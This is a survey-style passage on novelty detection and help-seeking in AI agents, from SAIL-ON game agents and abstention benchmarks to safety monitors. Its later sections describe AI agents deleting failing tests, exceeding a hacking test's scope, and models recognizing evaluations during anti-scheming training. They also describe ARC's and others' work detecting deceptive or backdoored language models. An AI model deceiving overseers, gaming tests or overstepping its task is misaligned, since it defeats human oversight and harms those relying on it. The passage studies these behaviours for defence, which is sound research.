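The baseline was the same agent without detection or repair, so its detection rate was necessarily 0%, and its performance is a more useful comparison. When missiles had a longer range, the baseline always lost its aircraft, whereas HYDRA's survived 64% of the time. But HYDRA destroyed the target in only 9% of these cases, so it was much better at avoiding losses than at completing the mission. With the protected site, however, calling off the attack was the right response.

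In each row, the false-alarm rate and the success rate before the change add up to 100%. Apparently HYDRA either raised an alarm whenever an ordinary attack failed, or its false alarms led to needless repairs that made the attacks fail. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet cover all the normal randomness of this simulator. Their detection rate also can't be SAIL-ON's usual measure, the share of correctly detected trials, because false alarms would have lowered that share below 100%.

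The test was easier than it looks in two ways. The agent learned from a news report that it had destroyed a protected site, so it could detect that change without making a prediction. The designers also chose by hand which parts of the model HYDRA could alter: weather zones, no-fly zones, protected sites near a target, missile ranges and the sturdiness of enemy units. These closely match the changes in the test.

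HYDRA sometimes gave the wrong explanation for a change outside this list. When enemy aircraft changed their patrol area or a more advanced enemy jet appeared, HYDRA concluded that ground missiles had a longer range. Its new plan kept away from the missiles and happened to avoid the jets too. HYDRA's predictions then matched the results again, but the repair could fail if the jets moved elsewhere.

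HYDRA also detects changes only after a battle ends, and it typically needed one battle to do so. That delay is short in a campaign of 20 battles, but it can be long enough to lose an aircraft.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested much cruder detectors than the agents above, which predict fairly specific outcomes. It used Angry Birds, where the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Four agents reported a change when their pass rate moved away from its usual value. The researchers combined eight changes with five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, and also tested 47 people with little experience of the game.

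People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first changed level. The best two agents, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, detected it in about 45%. Pig Shooter, which aims directly at the pigs, detected it in only about 15%, compared with 28% for an agent that shot at random. Pig Shooter's results were much the same from level to level, so a change often had no visible effect on its pass rate.

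Gamage and colleagues designed every changed level so that the usual solution would no longer work, and they call detection trivial for an agent that monitors whether that solution still works. But if an agent usually fails even on unchanged levels, its success rate can't drop much. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, Datalab passed no levels but correctly detected the change in only 27% of trials.

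The comparison favours people somewhat. People saw at most four normal levels per trial, while the agents saw up to 40, so people had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers also asked people after every level whether they had noticed a change. None of the four agents had a detector like those of HYDRA or Goel and colleagues, so the results don't show how much better people are than the best detectors.

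Seven other agents were told when the change occurred, so they were tested only on adaptation. Two of them eventually passed about 44% of the changed levels on average, compared with 84% for people. They did slightly better than people when wooden balls became magnetic, though only after more practice than people had. None of the agents could adapt to the slingshot's new position, partly because they relied on a supplied program that calculated shots for the old position.

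People were slower to detect changes they couldn't see before shooting, such as a stronger updraught. They were least likely to notice the updraught when the level required only a slightly different aim. Those who missed it adapted about as well as those who noticed it.

### Changes that the predictions don't cover

An agent can't discover that a prediction is false without testing it. In one of Goel and colleagues' changes, the pogoist was willing to trade but behaved normally until somebody approached it. The actor model never detected this change, but it quickly detected a version in which the pogoist started acting like a trader without being approached. An agent discovers that a new birch tree yields no rubber only if its plan happens to use a birch.

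More exploration would help the agent detect novelty, but it takes time away from the task, and every action lowered the agent's score in these trials. Goel and colleagues say their agent missed some novelties because it prioritized its task. Exploration can also do harm when actions can't be undone, since the agent might destroy the only materials it could have used.

Small changes in the probabilities of random events can take a long time to detect, even if the agent tests them constantly. If a loaded die shows a six on 20% of rolls instead of 16.7%, the difference takes about 500 rolls to reach two standard errors. An effect that occurs only in unusual circumstances, such as a new rent for properties with hotels, may not appear for several games unless the agent can read the new value directly.

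Comparing only final states, as HYDRA did in the military simulator, can also miss unexpected events along the way. If an aircraft takes an unexpected detour but still destroys the target and returns home, the final state matches the prediction, even though the detour might have been an early sign of a change that would matter in the next battle.

An agent that keeps updating its model could miss a gradual change. If rents rose by 1% in every game and the agent accepted each new value as normal, no single prediction would be far off, even after rents had doubled.

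## Acting on an alarm

An agent that has flagged a novelty can carry on, adapt to the new conditions, ask a person or a stronger system, or fall back to a safe state such as stopping. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice with a hotel robot that greets guests by name. If the robot meets a stranger with luggage, it asks for the person's name, takes pictures and learns the new face. It ignores a stranger without luggage, who probably isn't a guest. If it meets a moving object that isn't a person, it tells the staff. A self-driving car that meets an object it can't identify slows down by default.

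### The price of a question and the price of an error

Suppose an error does 200 times as much harm as asking. If the chance of an error is p, carrying on does 200p times as much harm as asking, on average, so the agent should ask whenever p exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%.

This assumes that the helper is always right. If the helper errs with probability q, asking is worthwhile only when p exceeds q + 0.5%. A method called learning to defer therefore accounts for the helper's performance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best rule then doesn't simply hand over the cases in which the agent is least certain, since the helper may be no better at those.

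A designer can convert a novelty alarm into a probability of error. The detector in the section on thresholds checked 10,000 inputs a day, of which 10 were novel, and under 2% of its alarms were real. Suppose the agent errs on half of the novel inputs and on one in 1,000 familiar ones. A flagged input then has about a 1% chance of causing an error, and an unflagged one about 0.1%. If a question costs 1 and an error costs 200, the agent should ask at every alarm, even though 98% of alarms are false. Its 509 questions a day would cost 509 and prevent about 5.25 errors, saving 1,050. If an error cost only 50, the same questions would save just 262, and the agent would do better to ignore the detector.

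A high share of false alarms can be acceptable when errors are serious, provided that someone can carefully answer 509 questions a day.

The calculation also depends on the agent's estimate of p. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies language-model agents that can pass a task to a stronger model partway through. They do so when the expected cost of continuing exceeds that of handing over. Shaikh proves that the excess cost of this rule depends on how well calibrated the agent's estimate of its own success is. The main danger is an agent that is confidently wrong, because it won't ask for help. With a threshold of 0.5%, the agent has to distinguish a 99.4% chance of success from a 99.6% one, and the calibration results in the section on uncertainty suggest that it is unlikely to do this on unfamiliar inputs.

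*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether agents ask for information they need when only a person can supply it. Most leading agents never asked, and delivered plausible but incorrect work. The benchmark's score combines precision and recall, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results, and the improvement carried over to other domains. The missing information in these tasks isn't necessarily novel in SAIL-ON's sense, but the results suggest that judging when to ask is partly trainable.

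### Risk and coverage

For a system that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Moving the threshold changes both, and plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve. The table shows both for the ten made-up animals and objects from the first section, on the assumption that the classifier labels all six familiar animals correctly. Any answer it gives for the four novel inputs is necessarily wrong. Declining carries a penalty of 1, and the last two columns give the total penalty for two different error penalties.

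| Answers scores up to | Coverage | Errors | Risk | Cost, error = 200 | Cost, error = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% | 204 | 5.5 |
| 0.55 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 402 | 5 |
| 0.65 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 800 | 6 |

The system should answer only four inputs when errors are serious, and eight when an error is only slightly worse than asking a question. Both choices use the same score and the same curve.

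The area under the curve summarizes the ordering without fixing a threshold. Averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives about 0.16 here, where a perfect ordering would give 0.11 and a random one 0.40. Unlike AUROC, this measure also counts mistakes on familiar inputs and doesn't penalize the system for answering an unfamiliar input correctly. But it depends on the mix of inputs in the test. Four in ten inputs here are novel, far more than most systems will meet, so the risk at a given coverage would usually be lower in practice.

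The curve also treats each input separately, which suits a classifier better than an agent. An aircraft can't decline to act for one second during a landing, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. That makes a timely request more valuable, according to work reviewed in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

### What SAIL-ON's organisers learned about adaptation

SAIL-ON's agents mostly had no option to stop or ask. They had to keep playing and were scored on how well they did. The CartPole3D and Monopoly trials showed that an agent could do well after a change without detecting it. Holder and colleagues conclude the same about the program as a whole, without giving figures, and note that some agents stayed robust without adapting at all. They add that agents have to divide their resources between detection and adaptation.

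In the program's last phase, agents had to characterize each novelty in terms of the eight types. Holder and colleagues report that this ability did not significantly help the agents adapt. Liu, Robertson and colleagues had argued instead that an agent can't choose a response until it has characterized the novelty.

The two positions may be about different kinds of characterization. Classifying a change under "relations" doesn't determine how an agent should respond, whereas the hotel robot's categories are tied to particular responses. HYDRA, the planner in the simulated air attacks, adapted by inferring that missiles now flew further, which is also a characterization but a much more specific one.

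If accurate detection adds little to recovery, it may be most useful for deciding when an agent should stop. SAIL-ON offers only indirect evidence for this, because games give no credit to an agent that halts and waits for help. The closest example is HYDRA, which rarely destroyed its target after the missiles' range increased but saved most of its aircraft.

Detection can still help recovery when adapting takes substantial resources, as it did for OTACON, which requested labels only after an alarm. Stopping requires faster detection than adapting does. An average delay of four episodes hardly matters in a trial with 160 changed episodes, but an alarm that late is useless if the agent makes a fatal mistake in the first one.

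### Asking for help in unfamiliar games

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could ask for help in time. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but could be anywhere in the test. An agent trained this way tends to run to the right and jump over the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards.

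At every step, the agent could ask an expert to choose the action. The expert was a second program trained on the test levels. The researchers compared five rules for when to ask, all based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One rule, for example, was to ask when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. They ran each rule on 1,000 levels at many thresholds and compared success rates when the rules asked equally often.

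Asking always beat not asking. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it reached the coin in the middle of the level. The five rules did not differ significantly.

The agent's rate of requests shows how weak the signal was. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from training, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask on 20% of steps in familiar levels. It also asked on very nearly 20% of steps in the changed levels. Its average uncertainty was evidently almost the same in both, so a detector based on more frequent requests would have missed the change.

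They then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and flags whatever falls outside it. It did better than the uncertainty rules when it used the agent's internal features, but only barely better with the raw image, in which the coin takes up few pixels. Neither version beat an agent that asked the expert for help at random. That agent roughly matched Deep SVDD and clearly outperformed the uncertainty rules, probably because it spread its requests over the whole level and so brought in the expert before the mistake.

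To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the test levels, which no real designer could do. Both far outperformed all the others. The rule that used the raw image triggered a request for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The rule that used the agent's features triggered requests less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had learned to trigger them near ledges, where coins often lay. The features apparently contained no information about the coin, since the agent had never needed any. A detector built on those features therefore could not have registered that the coin had moved, whatever its threshold.

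*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark with 19 environments: three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. At every step, the agent decides whether it or the expert is in control, so it can take control back after handing it over. Each step by the expert carries a penalty of α·R̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α runs from 0 to 1. If the expert scores 10 points in 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. Leaving everything to the expert then gives 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5 points when α is 0.5, and zero when α is 1. The benchmark averages performance over several values of α.

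The thresholds had to come from the training environment alone, so the researchers ran a rehearsal there with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real agent as the expert. Rules tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments, ahead of fixed policies such as tossing a coin at every step. This method requires knowing roughly how badly the agent will do in the new environment, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't make the rehearsal realistic enough.

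In a comparison of 23 methods and more than 2,600 resulting policies, no method was best in more than three environments, and random asking again did surprisingly well. Rules based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test brought little improvement in most cases, whereas replacing the rule with one trained on the test environment helped substantially in 10. The main weakness was therefore the rule, since a single threshold on a single score can't express "ask near ledges, but not when the path is clear".

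These results are evidence against using detectors to decide when an agent should stop and ask for help, but the tests leave out one of a detector's main advantages. An agent that asks at random on 20% of steps will do so for as long as it runs, while a good detector would trigger no requests until something changed. Every test level came from the changed environment, so the experiments show that current scores are poor at picking the right moment to ask after a change, but not how well they detect the change itself. The experts were also programs that answered instantly for a fixed penalty, which human experts would not do.

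### Avoiding errors that cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which doesn't work if one mistake ends the run. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask when an agent can learn safely from a mentor instead. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole run. The goal is for this chance to approach the mentor's as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a share of steps that falls towards zero.

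The first result is that no algorithm can guarantee this in general. For example, situations might lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, where learning the action for one section reveals nothing about the others. No single mistake carries a risk above 1 in 20,000. An agent that takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong, its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 80,000, whereas a mentor who knows the right actions would certainly survive.

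The second result is positive but needs assumptions. One is local generalization, which limits how quickly the mentor's advice becomes less reliable as situations differ. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L·‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless.

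1. An ordinary learning method predicts what the mentor would do, and asks occasional random questions to improve. This limits how often the agent is wrong.
2. Before acting, the agent finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that situation is further away than a set distance, it asks. This limits how much harm any one mistake can do.

The second part is a nearest-neighbour novelty detector, except that it compares the situation only with past cases of the same action. A car about to overtake would check for past cases of the mentor overtaking in similar conditions.

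*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from survival to reward. It shows that the agent can come close to the mentor's average reward even in a world with irreversible changes and infinitely many states, while again asking for help less and less often.

The guarantee is far from practical. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. The agent also has to measure the distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector. In CoinRun, an agent that measured distance in its own features would have classed a level with a displaced coin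 as entirely familiar. Local generalization, like the gap in the theorems on learnability, is an assumption that the agent's past experience can't confirm.

The mentor also has to be safe and available at every step, and has to answer before the agent acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Runtime monitors and fallbacks

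When nobody can answer in time, the agent needs a fallback it can carry out alone. Hodge and colleagues review assurance practice for autonomous systems, in which a novelty detector is one of several runtime monitors. An alarm can call a human operator or switch the system to a safer mode with reduced performance. In one design, the system calculates which states it could soon reach and passes control to a simpler safety controller if any are dangerous. Other designs use large pretrained models to work out a fallback at runtime.

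The detector's job depends on the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which developers claim the system is safe. For a traffic-sign reader built for European roads, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may be poorly covered by the training data. The reader may also have failed to learn a sign well represented in its training data. A detector that compares inputs with the training data may catch the first two cases but will probably miss the third, so Hodge and colleagues want monitors that also check the sensors, the model's outputs and its response time.

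Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned component, the argument has to cover several things:

- how the component could contribute to a hazard in the whole system, and what safety requirements follow from that
- whether the training data are complete, accurate and balanced enough for the intended domain
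- how the component performed in tests by independent people, on data that its developers did not use
- what the monitors will check in operation, what happens immediately after each kind of alarm, and who investigates it.

Release criteria can include how often and how accurately a system detects novelty. But Hodge and colleagues criticize researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still be dangerous. An unfamiliar input may be safe, but the safety case no longer covers what happens next.

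A safety case needs evidence about the fallback as well as the detector, including how often the fallback will be used needlessly. If a detector catches 90% of dangerous errors in time and the fallback then works in 95% of cases, together they prevent 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the accidents, so about one in seven still happens. False alarms also trigger the fallback, which can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops suddenly on a motorway.

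Some changes happen too gradually to need an emergency response. Hodge and colleagues contrast a warehouse robot whose lights fail with a farm robot whose crops gradually grow taller. The farm robot may need retraining rather than a fallback. Retraining can change what counts as familiar, so developers then have to update the detector and the safety case along with the model.

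## Using novelty detection as a safety mechanism for advanced AI

The usual argument for novelty detection as a safety measure is that systems make more mistakes when conditions change, and that a system that detects the change can ask for help or act cautiously before a mistake causes harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) makes this argument with examples such as a cleaning robot whose methods, learned in an office, could be dangerous on a factory floor. It also warns about confident errors, such as a wrong diagnosis that no doctor checks because the system never flagged it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) includes anomaly detection in a research agenda on monitoring and proposes that an alarm could alert an operator or trigger a conservative fallback policy.

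There is plenty of evidence that change causes errors, even in very strong systems. Holder and colleagues cite Go programs that were vulnerable to "cyclic" attacks, a new kind of play by their opponents. Novelty detection is also attractive because nobody has to list the dangers in advance. A filter for known kinds of harm catches only what its designers thought of, whereas a novelty detector might catch a hazard that nobody imagined. However, familiar data can't be used to establish an upper limit on how many such hazards the detector misses.

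When researchers first made this argument, most systems had a single task and a training set that people could describe. The argument is harder to apply to today's general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and software agents.

### What is familiar to a general model?

Every novelty score compares an input with some reference data. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the reference data are the training digits. A large language model is trained on much of the public internet, and its developers rarely publish a full list of the training data, so an outsider often can't check whether a topic is new to the model.

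Most tasks given to an advanced AI are new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose each request combines four topics out of 1,000. That allows about 41 billion combinations, so a billion training documents with one combination each would miss at least 97% of them. A detector that flags new combinations would flag nearly every request, while one that flags only new topics would flag almost none. Models handle many new combinations well, which is much of why people use them, so most of the extra alarms would be unnecessary.

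Hodge and colleagues describe a similar limit for vehicles. At the highest level of autonomy, the operational design domain covers the whole real world, so no input can fall outside it. A general assistant that accepts any request has much the same limit.

Novelty detection can use reference data other than the training data. For example, a bank that uses a language model to answer customers can collect ordinary conversations and flag whatever differs from them. Bai and co-authors (2022), cited in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests to a language model and found that it worked better with larger models.

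Flagging inputs that are unusual for a particular deployment works for keeping a system within its intended use, but it does not measure where the model becomes unreliable. A bank's system would flag a customer's request for a poem, even though the model could write one easily, but it could miss an ordinary-looking question that the model gets wrong because a tax rule changed last week.

### Recognizing questions a model can't answer

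Another approach is to check the model's own outputs for signs that it can't answer reliably. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., 2024) proposed a well-known method that samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is 0.50 nats, however the Paris answers are worded. Ten answers naming ten different cities would give 2.30 nats.

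Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. For example, a model asked why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity might give the same explanation ten times, although he won it for other work. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues more generally that a single threshold on uncertainty is a closed-world rule, which does not account for questions that nobody should try to answer. In its experiments, detecting unanswerable questions required a different signal than detecting wrong answers across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

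*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern facts that changed after the model's training. Others leave out something essential, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks how much medicine to give it. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem.

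Abstention among the 20 models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, ranged from near-perfect on one dataset of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

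An automatic judge decided whether each response was an abstention. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little. The benchmark also covers much more than novelty. For example, some questions are unanswerable because they leave out a detail, even though nothing in them is unfamiliar. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) adds that the benchmark doesn't distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that are too hard for the model, although a safe system might need to decline both.

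Results from 2026 are mixed. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, where they must answer from a given passage that doesn't always contain the answer. Leading models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without further training did so for 29% to 51%.

Models do much worse when they have no text to check. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compares models answering from memory with models that can retrieve documents, and includes questions based on pages written after a cut-off date, which come closer to real novelty. The table shows one setting of each of three models. The last column, calculated from the published rates, treats each decision to answer or decline as a binary novelty score and counts every answerable question the model didn't attempt as a false alarm.

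| Model | Retrieval | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions not attempted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 45.0% | 30.1% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 87.7% | 21.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 3.7% | 2.4% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 71.3% | 4.9% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | No | 43.0% | 24.0% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | 70.3% | 2.4% | 0.84 |

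Without retrieval, the models were only slightly better than chance at declining the right questions. The large difference between the two Gemini models comes mostly from how readily each declines questions in general. Retrieval helped all three models, presumably because it is easier to see that an answer is missing from a document than from memory. Without retrieval, the models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of their responses to the unanswerable questions, treating something new as something that doesn't exist.

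Models also did poorly at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions in two tests that removed the correct answer. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models abstained on 0% to 63% of questions when the correct answer was available. Replacing it with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models. OpenAI's Astra had the largest increase, from 63.0% to 74.1%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56 by the same calculation. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), which used clinical questions, the best model chose "insufficient information" in 38% of cases, and GPT-5 gave an unsupported answer in 81%.

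Training can improve abstention. In *SAGE-QA*, further training of three open-weight models reduced both wrong answers to unanswerable questions and needless refusals. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to match or beat much larger ones at handling unanswerable questions, and found that stronger reasoning models were not consistently better at it. Like garbage classes, this training is limited by its examples, which cover only the kinds of unanswerable question that somebody collected.

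*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution and still answer it. If so, a detector that reads a model's internal activity could identify such problems better than one that relies on the model's answers.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

A system may be neither uncertain nor clumsy in an unfamiliar situation, although the case for novelty detection assumes it will be one or the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives an example from CoinRun, the game described in the last section. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it often ignored the coin.

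In another of their games, the agent collects keys to open chests. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the game had the same kinds of objects but more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

Whether a detector would flag these changes depends on what it measures.

- Confidence scores are unlikely to work, as the tests by Trinh and colleagues showed.
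- Distances between the agent's features fail if the features leave out the coin.
- Detectors that use the raw image have the necessary information, but a general anomaly detector gained little from it in the same tests.
- A detector based on failed predictions could raise an alarm when the agent reaches the right-hand wall and gets no reward. By then the agent has already passed the coin, and many systems get no reward signal in use.
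- A symbolic model of the level, like those of some SAIL-ON agents, could register the coin's new position immediately, provided that its designers had included the coin's position among the things to check.

Even a perfect detector of moved coins wouldn't show whether the agent had learned the wrong goal. An agent that had learned to seek coins would still succeed, so the change would be a nuisance novelty for it. A score computed only from the level is the same for this agent as for one that fails because it learned the wrong goal.

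Such an alarm could still help with goal misgeneralization if the overseer knows what to look for and has time to intervene. It would alert the overseer that the intended goal and its usual substitute no longer coincide, which is a good time to check the agent's behaviour.

### Harm without novelty

Some harm requires no unfamiliar input. A request for a fraudulent email can look much like one for an ordinary business email. A model can give a deceptive answer to a question it has seen thousands of times. An agent asked to fix a program can instead use everyday commands to delete the tests that the program fails.

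An agent can also exceed the scope of a task that already involves risky actions. Suppose several agents are being tested on their hacking abilities, and they break into a real company's computers and exchange messages even though the test should have kept them isolated. A detector of unusual commands might miss the attack because the test itself involves hacking, but a detector that monitors communication between the agents might flag it.

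Developers look for such behaviour in tests before release, but models can sometimes recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that recognizing a test made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

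A developer might record how a model behaves in tests and use these records as the familiar data for novelty detection. If the model behaves differently in real use, the records don't represent its normal behaviour there. Ordinary inputs may even be more dangerous than unusual ones, contrary to the usual assumption, if the model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test.

A novelty detector can monitor what an agent does, such as which files it opens, which computers it contacts and how much data it sends, instead of or in addition to its inputs. This would catch some agents that exceed their task, although a fixed rule, such as a ban on contacting outside computers, may do the same job more simply. Monitoring actions wouldn't catch a deceptive answer that reads like an honest one, because that would require evidence of how the model produced the answer.

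### Monitoring internal activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces in an unusual way, whether or not the input is unusual. The Alignment Research Center proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report information it has computed but doesn't show in its output.

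In *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, Neyman illustrates the problem with a robot arm that researchers tried to train to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to move in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. On a new input, the model predicts that the cameras will still show the diamond. Usually this is because the diamond stays in place, but it could also be because a thief has tampered with the cameras.

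1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe and really is, and find an explanation of how the model's internal calculations lead to that prediction.
2. For a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

The first step is largely unsolved. ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of "explanation" and that such explanations might be impossible to find in large models.

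ARC hoped that the method could also detect deception. A model might answer honestly in training because it has calculated that its survival depends on honesty, then give false answers in use when that calculation changes. Both kinds of answer involve the same parts of the model. But its answers in training would vary with what it believes, while its answers in use would also vary with its strategy, and a good enough explanation might distinguish the two.

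The trusted cases may include some undetected tampering, so ARC suggests assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share ε of those cases. For example, suppose the diamond is safe in 95% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.5% because a guard stops the thief, and in 0.5% because a dog does. With ε at 1%, the dog could be a bad reason, because the other two reasons explain 99.5% of the cases, so the method would raise an alarm whenever the dog saved the diamond. The guard would cause no alarm, because without the guard the other reasons explain only 95.5%. Rare but legitimate reasons cause false alarms unless ε is small enough, and choosing a small ε requires very clean data.

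### Experiments on planted behaviour

Researchers don't have a reliable supply of models that deceive people on their own, so they train unusual behaviour into models and try to detect it. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as possible when the prompt names Alice but follow a fallible rule when it names Bob. A detector has to tell from the model's internal activity which method the model is using.

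Johnston and colleagues made this test harder, because a detector could succeed in the earlier version just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. They used 16 names for each character type, fitted the detectors only to easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with different names. The Mahalanobis detector did no better than before on most tasks and much worse on several, so part of its earlier success probably came from the names.

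Many detectors were tested on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for four of the tasks. The "best" columns use whichever detector scored highest on the test, which nobody could have chosen in advance.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
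| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Results for Llama were also close to chance on three other tasks, but in those tasks the model had not learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for city populations and sentiment, so the failures on those two tasks are more informative. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the technique may suit low-stakes uses but isn't ready for high-stakes ones.

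More elaborate methods didn't clearly help. One detector used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into more interpretable features. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of plain Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier report from the same project, found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activity levels. Evaluating test inputs in batches worked better than scoring them one at a time.

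Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better results with a different kind of evidence. They make many copies of a model with slightly altered weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on a set of trusted examples, and the loss on the new input when the original model's own answer counts as correct. If the model handles the new input in the same way as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation

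s(x) = (1/n) Σ_i corr_w(ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)),

where z_1 to z_n are the trusted examples, ŷ is the original model's answer to x, and w runs over the altered weights. A low score indicates an anomaly. Suppose four altered copies have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, and one with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0.

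The theory behind the method is that planted behaviour has to leave ordinary performance intact, or people would discover it. The behaviour should therefore depend mainly on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary answers, so its losses should vary independently of the losses on those answers. There is less reason to expect the method to work against harmful behaviour that uses the same mechanisms as ordinary work.

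Keenan and colleagues tested language models that had backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The table gives AUROCs for their small Gemma models after full training.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four earlier detectors | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
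| A user whose biography suggests a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
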